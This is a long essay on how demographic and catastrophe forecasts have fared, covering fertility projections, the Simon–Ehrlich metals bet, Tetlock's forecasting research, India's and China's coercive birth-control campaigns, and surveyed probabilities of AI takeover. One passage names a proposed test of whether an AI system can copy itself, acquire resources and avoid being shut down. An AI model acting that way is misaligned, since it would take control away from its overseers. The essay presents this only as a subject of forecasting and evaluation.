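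In 2021 the statisticians expected the rate to reach a low of 0.70 in 2024 and then rise. In 2023 they instead forecast a further fall to 0.65 in 2025, according to The Japan Times (2023). But the rate reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported, and to about 0.8 in 2025. The 2021 forecast had been nearly right, and the statisticians dropped it just before the rate began to rise. As in Britain in the 1960s, they put too much weight on the latest few years.

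Two years of rising births are weak evidence of a lasting recovery, and a fertility rate of 0.8 is still among the lowest in the world. The UN assumes that Korean fertility will reach 1 by the middle of the century and 1.3 by 2100, but it still projects that the population will fall from 52 million to 22 million, according to Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026). The UN projected 30 million when the rate was still 1.1.

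### When the world's population will peak

In *Terra Incognita*, published in August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity is now probably below replacement fertility for the first time ever. On their forecast, world population would peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN's latest forecast, from 2024, has it peaking at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

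They separated the fertility history of 236 countries since 1950 into a factor common to all countries and a trend for each one. The common factor peaked in 1978. The country trends account for the current decline, and 219 of them point down, with none leveling off. They also found that 37 countries with recent data had 9.3 percent fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 1.65 million.

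This is good evidence that the UN's figures are too high for those countries. But they account for only about an eighth of the world's births, and many of the countries with the highest fertility, especially in Africa, do not register births reliably. The model also describes past trends, and those that have not yet leveled off may still do so. In 1971 Ehrlich saw no sign that most poor countries were moving toward smaller families, but they soon did.

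The UN expects nearly 10 billion people in 2056, so a peak of 9 billion would make its projection for that year almost a tenth too high. That error would be larger than any in the National Research Council's comparison, though in the usual direction. The UN's projections have been moving closer to those of its critics. Its 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 percent probability of a peak this century, compared with about 30 percent a decade earlier.

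Fernández-Villaverde has given different dates for when global fertility fell below replacement. In May 2024 he said it had probably happened in 2023, according to *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania publication. The August paper says only that humanity is likely below replacement "as of 2026". In November, in *The Luxury of Children*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) dated the change to "last year", meaning 2025.

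These differences matter less than they seem to. Nobody observes the world's fertility rate directly, and the replacement level is also uncertain. It is closer to 2.2 than to 2.1, because more girls in poor countries die before they can have children. If fertility is falling by 0.02 a year, an error of 0.06 in either number moves the crossing by three years. The shifting dates show that an announced crossing year is an estimate with a margin of several years, though it sounds like a measurement. The UN estimates slightly higher fertility and projects a slower decline, so it puts the crossing about two decades from now.

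### From fewer births to collapse

Phrases like "global birth crash", from Eberstadt and Norrick's *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* (2026), tend to merge the question of whether the world's population will shrink with the question of whether that would do great harm.

The harm probably depends on how low fertility goes. Without migration, a country with 1.8 children per woman loses half its population in four or five generations. At 1.5 children, the same loss takes about two generations, and at 1.0 it takes less than one. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect rates near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. At the bottom of that range, the main problem is the number of old people relative to people of working age. On the UN's figures, South Korea in 2100 would have almost as many people of retirement age as of working age.

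The demographers Ronald Lee and Andrew Mason, working with colleagues on data from 40 countries, published the best-known argument against alarm over low birth rates in *Science* in 2014. A slowly shrinking population needs to spend less than a growing one on equipping and housing additional workers, so it can spend more on living better. They concluded that fertility moderately below replacement is good for living standards, while very low fertility undermines them and strains government budgets. In 1935, the New Zealand Herald's *Lower Birth-Rates* had already described a writer who expected a smaller population to have more wealth per person.

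Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied seven decades of data in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026) and found that falling birth rates had not slowed economic growth. They argue that when young workers are scarce, companies invest in labor-saving technology, which raises productivity. Countries and regions with lower birth rates had more patents for such technology. To check that the shortage of young people was the cause, they compared countries that lost different shares of their population in the Second World War. The loss of young people explained the results more than population size did.

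This is strong evidence against the idea that fewer births automatically mean a weaker economy. It is weaker evidence about a country with one child per woman, because hardly any place in those seven decades had fertility that low for long enough for small generations to make up the whole workforce. Japan comes closest, with fertility below replacement for about fifty years and a population that has been falling for more than fifteen. In earlier work with two colleagues, Fernández-Villaverde found that Japan's output per working-age adult grew about as fast as that of the United States between 1998 and 2019. Japan's total output grew much more slowly, which makes debts and pensions hard to pay.

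Researchers at the University of Texas argue that depopulation would be a loss in the long run. They told the university's magazine Life & Letters (2025) that it is no coincidence that poverty fell and lives lengthened while the population was large and growing. Their argument relies on the same loop from people to ideas as the hyperbolic models of growth. Population and living standards rose together for two centuries, but that doesn't show which caused the other, so the argument rests mainly on the theory. It also concerns a later period than the study by Acemoglu and colleagues, so they could both be right. Labor-saving machines could keep incomes rising for decades, even if a much smaller population in 2200 would make fewer discoveries.

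Warnings about low birth rates have better grounds than Ehrlich's had for expecting no adequate response. Farmers could earn more by growing scarce grain, but no similar price rises when children become scarce, which is why Fernández-Villaverde (2026) titled his essay *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*. Singapore has committed close to 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives this financial year, but its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. Still, the baby boom also happened without a market to cause it, and no demographer of the 1930s predicted it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write "We do not know" about whether birth rates will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound as women who postponed children have them, and little more unless society changes greatly. They warn against the "pretense of knowledge" and name slow growth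 as the main economic consequence, which is much less severe than collapse.

### Low fertility after the false alarm

The total fertility rate in England and Wales has been below replacement since 1973. It is now about 1.4, lower than the 1.7 that alarmed people in 1933. Somebody who remembered the 4.4 million forecast might well have wrongly dismissed the low figures of the 1970s as temporary. Charles's lowest variant failed because it extended a decline that was already ending. That failure was a good reason to distrust long extrapolations of a falling birth rate, but not to doubt the low birth rates that demographers were measuring in the 1970s.

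Asia News Network's recent *Korean population could drop by 85% in next 100 years* takes its headline from the most pessimistic variant of a projection, as newspapers did in the 1930s. But the median variant is 11.15 million people and the most optimistic is 15.73 million. South Korea has about 52 million people today, so even the best case is a loss of two-thirds. Charles's variants for England and Wales ranged from 4.4 to 33.6 million, and the lowest depended on fertility continuing to fall toward zero, whereas Korea will shrink enormously if fertility merely stays low. Some forecasts about AI likewise depend on progress continuing at its present pace, while models of an intelligence explosion depend on the pace itself continuing to rise.

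The record since 1973 is also evidence against the harm people feared in the 1930s. The population of England and Wales has grown by about 13 million despite low fertility, because of immigration, longer lives and the momentum of the baby boom. The world's population has momentum too, but it can't grow through immigration, so it must eventually fall if fertility stays below replacement.

Demographers now agree that most people live in countries with fertility below replacement and that the world is getting older. The projections of the UN and two other research groups agree until about 2050, and most of the people who will be over 60 then are already adults. Population after that depends on the fertility of people whose parents are still children. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, extends four scenarios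 to 2300. In 2100 the largest population is 1.6 times the smallest. By 2300 the scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, with 4.2 billion in the central scenario, where fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman.

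## Dates, probabilities and bets: how certainty was stated and tested

Demographers who project between 1 billion and 15 billion people for 2300 are admitting how little they know about that year. Ehrlich seldom admitted such uncertainty about famine. Over fifty years he made his predictions as flat statements, scenarios and probabilities, and the form he used largely determined whether anyone could later show that he was wrong.

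### Flat statements, scenarios and probabilities

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The forecast was unqualified and had a date, so anyone could check it in 1980, and it was false. The book's scenarios could not be checked this way because Ehrlich called them possibilities, and something that never happened may still have been possible.

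A forecast stated as certain also becomes impossible to check if its defenders drop the date. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) quotes a 2015 opinion by Paul Murtaugh, who called Ehrlich's argument "irrefutable" and thought that only "the timing and severity" of the reckoning were uncertain. By that standard, a famine in 1975 and a slow decline over five centuries would both confirm the forecast. The only claim left is that a finite planet cannot support endless growth, which most of Ehrlich's critics would grant.

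A forecast stated as a probability needs a date to be tested, just as a flat prediction does. The Guardian's *Paul Ehrlich, a prophet of global population doom* (2011) reported that Ehrlich saw only a 10 percent chance of avoiding a collapse of global civilization. The Guardian (2018) reported that he called collapse a "near certainty" in the next few decades. He was 85 by then, and the period he gave could run past 2050.

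One of Paul Ehrlich's most ridiculed remarks had both a date and a probability. He said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* reports this as a claim that England's end was "likely", but even money means 50 percent. Someone certain that England would survive would therefore have given the actual outcome only twice the probability Ehrlich did. The remark was absurd because nothing in 1969 made the end of England remotely that probable, and people could have said so at the time.

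### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, offered to take the bet on England or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. He expected the higher prices caused by a shortage to lead people to use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, and prices to end up lower than before the shortage. Ehrlich could choose any raw material and any date more than a year away. With the scientists John Holdren and John Harte, he chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, saying the principle mattered more than the money, according to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*.

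On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. If the metals' inflation-adjusted value was higher in September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich's side would. Ehrlich's side could lose no more than the original $1,000, since a price cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, therefore analyze the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something he does not own and hopes to buy it back for less. A clause would have canceled the bet if the United States had been at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were massing in Saudi Arabia that day, but the war with Iraq did not begin until January.

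All five metals had become cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 percent, copper by about 20 percent, and nickel and chromium by only a little. The two sides multiplied each metal's price change by $200, so a 24 percent fall cost Ehrlich $48. The whole basket fell 36 percent, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* (2025), which came to roughly $365 in 1980 money. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent in the meantime, so in October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

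Tin became cheaper partly because prospectors found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon and packagers switched to aluminum and plastic, much as Simon's theory predicted. But a cartel of producing countries had also been holding tin off the market to keep the price up, and when it ran out of money in October 1985, the price dropped from $5.50 a pound to $2.50 in five months. The starting date also helped Simon. Meadows (1991), the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported the argument that metals were unusually expensive in 1980 because the second oil shock had raised the cost of everything that takes a lot of energy to make. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*.

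### The same bet in other decades

Economists have since recalculated the bet's outcome for every starting year for which they have prices. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) used the bet's original measure, inflation-adjusted prices. Human Progress instead divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the hours of work needed to buy them.

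| Rerun | Periods | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Price after inflation | Ehrlich in 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | Price after inflation | Ehrlich in 59.5% |
| Human Progress | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | Hours of work | Simon in 54.2% |
| Human Progress | 73 ten-year periods, without war years | Hours of work | Simon in 69.9% |

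Kiel and colleagues found that 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich in the series and 1998 to 2008 was the best. The last row of the table leaves out the War on Terror, and with it most of the 2000s commodity boom, so it removes many of the periods in which Ehrlich would have done well.

These percentages are all less reliable than the number of periods suggests. Two ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, so 109 years of prices contain only ten separate decades. If a coin toss decided each decade, Ehrlich would still win six or more of the ten about 38 percent of the time. The reruns are therefore weak evidence that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet, though they are good evidence that a single decade proves little.

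Prices over longer periods support Simon's actual claim, that they would not rise in the long run. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, yet Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much after inflation as they did then. Measured in the hours of work needed to buy it, the basket became 87 percent cheaper by 2019, according to Human Progress.

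Ehrlich said the bet did not "mean anything". He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected the prices to rise eventually, but worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb what people do to it. Meadows reports a more technical objection, that prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. She suggested alternatives to price, such as the grade of ore that miners dig and the capital needed to produce a ton of pure metal, though nobody routinely published such figures.

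These are good reasons not to judge forecasts of famine or species loss by the price of tin. But in 1974 Ehrlich wrote, in a passage that Bauch quotes, that accessible supplies of many key minerals would be "nearing depletion" before 1985. If he had been right, prices should have risen by 1990, even if they react only when supplies are nearly gone. The bet did test one of his dated claims, using a measure he had agreed to in advance.

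### The bets that Simon refused

Simon offered to bet again, this time for $20,000. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a different wager, that 15 trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004. They predicted, for example, more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland per person, fewer species and more deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, comparing the offer to predicting better performances at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the condition of the track instead.

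*Truth Serum*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, summarizes an attempt by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak to work out who would have won 15 bets that were never made. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon had suggested measuring human welfare directly, through life expectancy, food and deaths from disease. On those measures he would have won nearly everything, losing only on skin cancer. Life expectancy, for example, rose by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, to 68.7.

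The two lists test different parts of the same alarming forecast. Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the trends, and Simon wanted to bet on the harm the trends were supposed to cause. Both sides could have won their own bets, just as Ehrlich had been right about population and wrong about famine. Caplan also notes that the 15 claims are mild compared with anything in Ehrlich's books. The prospect of losing money seems to have made Ehrlich more careful.

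### How Ehrlich described his record

Ehrlich largely stood by *The Population Bomb* in later years. *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (Null, 2015) reports that he said in 2015, "I do not think my language was too apocalyptic", and added that it would be even more so today. That year he also told the New York Times that his timetables had no significance because timing means something very different to an ecologist, in a column discussed by Econlib (2015). According to Reason, he conceded in 2018 that many "details and timings" had been wrong but held that the book was correct overall. After more criticism in 2022, he wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science", arguing that his work had always gone through peer review.

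Paul Ehrlich's best attempt at a factual defense was his claim, in Climate One's *The Population Bomb, 50 Years Later*, that between 200 and 500 million people had starved or died of illness related to poor nutrition since the book appeared. The lower figure matches the "hundreds of millions" he forecast in 1968, but it covers fifty years instead of ten and includes deaths from illness as well as starvation. In 1968 he had put starvation deaths at 3.5 million a year, which would come to 175 million over fifty years. Most of the lower figure is therefore what one would expect if the annual number of deaths had not risen.

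Ehrlich's forecast had no significance without its timetable. Hunger killed millions of people every year before, during and after the 1970s, and only the date and the number distinguished his prediction from what was already happening.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock examined whether experts generally forecast better than this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 probability estimates over some two decades from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average the experts scored worse than if they had given each answer a one-in-three chance. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called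 certain did not happen.

Tetlock also gave them a questionnaire on how they thought. He used it to distinguish hedgehogs, who explained most things by one big idea, from foxes, who drew on many small ideas and changed their minds easily. The foxes did modestly better than chance but worse than simple statistical models. The hedgehogs did worse than the foxes, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they knew enough to explain away evidence that did not fit. Ehrlich sounds like a hedgehog, but so does Simon, who explained nearly everything by human ingenuity and won their bet, so we can't use the label to decide who is right in a particular dispute.

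In a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's team identified *superforecasters*, the top 2 percent of its volunteers, whose accuracy held up from one year to the next. But most of their questions were settled within a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of experts in the older study had fallen toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

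Accuracy did not decline equally for every subject. In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

Brier scores do little to separate good forecasts from bad ones when an event may happen only once. Suppose one forecaster gives every danger of a certain kind a 0.4 percent chance and another gives it 3 percent. If the danger does not materialize, both have excellent scores. It would take about a hundred independent dangers, none of which materialized, to favor the lower estimate by a factor of 14, and there are not a hundred superintelligences to observe.

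### Stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that Grace and colleagues conducted in the autumn of 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, describes a tournament they ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The table gives each group's median answers and the personal estimates of Christiano and Hinton.

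| Who, and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
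| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover, no date | 22% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within thirty years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at the fastest pace of development | "something like a coin flip" |

Grace and colleagues got 10 percent when they asked about a disaster caused by losing control of AI and 5 percent when they asked about the same disaster caused by AI in any way. No one person could consistently give both answers, because the broader event includes the narrower one. Different respondents answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The way the question was asked had an even larger effect when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about human extinction from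 any cause by 2100. The median was 5 percent when people wrote a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they used a scale with examples of very rare events.

Christiano's estimates also depend on which event he is estimating. In the same 2023 post in which he put a takeover at 22 percent, he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by takeover or otherwise. He warned readers that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. But that variation is much too small to explain his move from 22 percent with no date to even odds within three years.

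One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's remarks can be checked sooner. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Most of those children will start American kindergarten in the autumn of 2028. But "a fair chance" is ambiguous. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success, and Tetlock and Gardner report that the officer who wrote this meant odds of three to one against. If Yudkowsky meant 50 percent, the children's survival will count against him by a factor of two, compared with a forecaster who was sure they would survive. If he meant 80 percent, it will hardly count against him.

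### Whether such numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for calculating its probability, so in their view the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They noted that the estimates of a fairly pessimistic AI specialist and a fairly optimistic superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100.

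The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still imply one. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people who avoid percentages still have to say "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which carries the same information less clearly. Decisions also imply probabilities. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule pays for itself if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

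With these invented figures, the superforecasters and the AI specialists would both approve the rule, despite their disagreement. If the rule cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 percent, which lies between their two estimates of extinction. The decision would then depend on numbers that nobody can verify. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an unverifiable estimate cannot justify an expensive policy by itself. But a rough estimate is enough to justify cheap measures, and someone who calls the risk negligible needs evidence too.

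### Betting on the end of the world

In 2017 Caplan bet Yudkowsky that unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

A bet like this is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends, and its terms are weak evidence of how likely that is. The pessimist receives money now and repays double after thirteen years, which amounts to 5.5 percent annual interest. If he would otherwise borrow at that rate, he should accept even if he expects no catastrophe. If he could borrow at 3 percent, he should accept only if he puts the risk above about 27 percent, and at zero interest only if he puts it above 50 percent. He also has to want the money now, and the optimist has to trust him to pay years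 later, after his forecast has failed embarrassingly.

Prediction markets have the same flaw, since a share that pays out on extinction is worthless to its owner whether or not extinction happens. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at interest rates instead, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be rich soon. Both expectations should push rates up, so a high rate could not show whether investors feared AI or were enthusiastic about it.

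### What makes a warning checkable

Meadows described a bet that went much better than any of these. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that one of the next three years would be the warmest on record by three measures, on land, at sea and in the lower atmosphere. He won within six months. The loser, Hugh Ellsaesser, said Hansen had "lucked out" and kept his opinion. The bet had a date and exact measurements, but Ellsaesser had not said beforehand what result would make him reconsider, and neither had Ehrlich when he bet on metals.

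A warning that others can check needs a date, signs that should appear before that date, and a result that would make the forecaster withdraw the warning. Pessimists Archive makes this demand of Yudkowsky by quoting Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before the reason for expecting it looks wrong.

Someone might start by giving equal probability to Christiano's estimate of even odds of a takeover and to a view that rules a takeover out. If AI development then runs at full speed until November 2029 without a takeover, that person should lower the probability of Christiano's estimate from one-half to one-third. This would noticeably weaken the estimate but fall far short of refuting it, so most of the information would have to come from the earlier signs.

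Early evidence that would narrow disagreement about AI risk is hard to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer. The best one was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

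Yudkowsky and Soares's undated claim would be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques and people survived. Any evidence that could change their minds before then would have to come from weaker systems, and it would count for more if they described it in advance.

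## What acting on the warnings cost, and whether it prevented the harm

Governments acted on population warnings long before anyone could check the forecasts. Officials in India and China sterilized millions of people, many against their will, and in China they forced women to have abortions. Fear of population growth also led American foundations to pay for the plant breeding that helped end Asia's food shortages. So whether acting was wise depends on what people did as well as on whether the forecast was right.

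### India's sterilization campaign

India's first five-year plan, in the early 1950s, already included population control. In 1955 two American experts helped the health minister write her first policy statement on it, as Prakash recounts in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*. By the mid-1960s the Ford Foundation was paying for much of India's population program and had placed consultants inside the ministry.

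In 1966 India's central government began paying states 11 rupees for each intrauterine device inserted and 30 for each vasectomy. States could pass the money on to patients, and many of those who came forward were desperate. In Bihar, which had a famine that year, 100,000 people had one of the two procedures, and 200,000 did the next year. In 1967 a new health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, wanted to make sterilization compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused.

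President Lyndon Johnson talked about population with Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in 1966, when she came to Washington to discuss food aid. No record of the conversation exists, but soon afterwards she accepted a committee's plan to reverse a fall in IUD insertions. Prakash concludes that the Americans had used aid as leverage. In public, Johnson asked countries short of food to spend more on "voluntary family planning programs".

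In June 1975 a court convicted Indira Gandhi of electoral malpractice. She declared a national Emergency, which suspended civil liberties, and the government soon gave each state a sterilization quota. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how officials filled the quotas by withholding pay and promotions from teachers and other employees, and by demanding a sterilization certificate from people who wanted housing, irrigation water or a ration card. Surgeons performed 8.3 million sterilizations in 1976–77, nearly twice the target of 4.3 million. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from 1.5 million the year before. The World Bank provided $66 million for the sterilization programs between 1972 and 1980, and Air & Space quotes the bank's president, Robert McNamara, welcoming that India was "moving to effectively address its population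 problem".

Even if each of the 8.3 million sterilizations had prevented one birth by 1980, India would have had only about 1 percent fewer people to feed that year, and the difference would have been entirely small children. Singh and Vincent found no evidence in household surveys that the campaign lowered fertility. Officials with quotas to fill had little reason to avoid sterilizing older men who already had all the children they wanted.

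Singh and Vincent also compared crime in the districts where sterilization rose fastest with crime in the others. After the campaign, murders were about 17 percent higher and reported rapes about 33 percent higher than the comparison predicted, and the gap lasted for decades. Coercion was not random, so some other difference between the districts could explain part of this. But the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and property crime did not rise comparably. The later effects are harder to interpret because most of the offenders were too young for the campaign to have targeted them. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) links the campaign to lower vaccination rates afterwards. In March 1977 voters removed Gandhi from office, and fewer than a million people were sterilized in the following year.

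### Song Jian and the one-child policy

China's one-child policy began in 1980, after most of the fall in fertility had happened. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) puts the total fertility rate at close to six in 1970 and 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. *Charging Complicity in Abuses, Ignoring Beneficial Engagement* (2023) gives a fall from 5.8 to 2.3. In the 1970s a campaign called "later, longer, fewer" promoted late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte and colleagues describe workplace birth quotas and officials who tracked women's menstrual cycles, and conclude that coercion was the main reason for the fall. Other scholars consider the 1970s rules fairly moderate.

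China's leaders had reasons to worry about population growth in 1980. Grain output per person in 1977 was no higher than in 1955, and women aged 15 to 19 outnumbered those aged 45 to 49 by almost three to one, so births would rise even if each woman had few children. Leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, and the missile scientist Song Jian then gave them a scientific argument for it. He had trained in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines and other systems, in the Soviet Union and was a protégé of Mao's science adviser, according to the *Science* review *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine, 2010).

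Song had access to computers, which few Chinese demographers had. His group claimed that China, which already had nearly a billion people, should ideally have 700 million or fewer in about 2080, and that only a fertility rate close to one child per woman could achieve this. As in the British projections of the 1930s, the results depended most on the assumed fertility rate. At three children per woman, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the one before, so births roughly quadruple in four generations, whereas at one child per woman they fall to about a twentieth.

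The anthropologist Greenhalgh, in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), traced the core ideas of the one-child policy to Western science. Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song adapted the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that one child for nearly everyone was the only solution. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* disputes part of her account, because the program of a European conference she discusses lists no Club of Rome members. But Whyte and colleagues also say that *The Limits to Growth* influenced Song's group, so the dispute is mainly about how the ideas reached him.

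Song could calculate the population that each fertility rate would produce, but not whether the government needed force to bring fertility down. Two researchers calculated in 1985 that a limit of two well-spaced children could have brought China's fertility to about replacement level. South Korea and Taiwan fell below that level through economic growth and voluntary programs. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations, yet fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s and didn't begin a lasting fall until near the end of the decade. It is now about one child per woman, and since 2025 the government has paid parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. The UN's central projection for China in 2100 is 633 million people, which is below the population Song considered ideal.

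### How much of this was Ehrlich's doing

Critics often blame *The Population Bomb* for both campaigns, but the dates do not support the strongest version of this claim, made by Pessimists Archive, that both governments adopted Ehrlich's ideas. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, makes the weaker claim that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the campaigns. India was paying for sterilizations two years before the book came out. The US foreign aid agency set up its population program in 1965, according to Nicholas Eberstadt's essay *Insect-ifying Humanity* (Washington Free Beacon, 2026). Mao called for a ten-year birth control program in 1957, and China set national targets for slower growth in 1971. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) uses the archive of the official inquiry into the Emergency to show that India's government saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty, an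 idea that was well established before the Emergency.

Ehrlich's book took up a plan for compulsory sterilization that came from India, proposed by Chandrasekhar, and argued that the United States should have pressed India to carry it out. Eberstadt quotes his defense, "Coercion? Perhaps, but for a good cause". In 1990 Ehrlich called China's program the most successful on record, though in 2018 he said he had never supported coercive policies. He is responsible for arguing for coercion, but he did not start either program. He may have made such measures more respectable among Western donors after he became famous in 1970, but nobody has measured that effect. The general alarm about population, which ministers, foundations and the World Bank had shared for years, had a much larger effect.

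### Whether the warnings prevented the famine

The defense that Ehrlich's warning prevented the famine has to be consistent with the history of the new wheat. The table's dates come from Air & Space; a memoir by Lester Brown, the American agricultural official Ehrlich quoted, in The Globalist's *U.S.-India* (2014); and the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Agriculture Program in India*.

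| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943 | The Rockefeller Foundation begins its farm program in Mexico |
| 1963 | India invites Borlaug, who sends seeds of his Mexican wheats |
| November 1965 | Brown warns Washington of a huge Indian crop shortfall |
| 1966 | India orders 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed |
| Spring 1968 | The new wheat yields more grain than India can easily store |
| May 1968 | *The Population Bomb* appears |
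| February 1970 | A television appearance turns the book into a best seller |

Ehrlich's book cannot have caused the breeding, the seed order or the 1968 harvest. Semidwarf wheat had also spread widely before he became famous. The US Department of Agriculture counted 0.6 million hectares of it in eight countries in 1966 and 10.6 million in 1970.

An older population alarm could have helped, as far as the dates show. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956* (Perkins, 1990) shows that the foundation's scientists saw rapid population growth as the main source of hunger and communist subversion, and set out to raise yields in response. They also had other motives. Mexico was importing about 55 percent of its wheat when the program began (Borlaug, 1968, *The Impact of Wheat Breeding*), which was a reason to breed better wheat regardless of population growth. Ehrlich's book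 could also have helped sustain funding for farm research in the 1970s.

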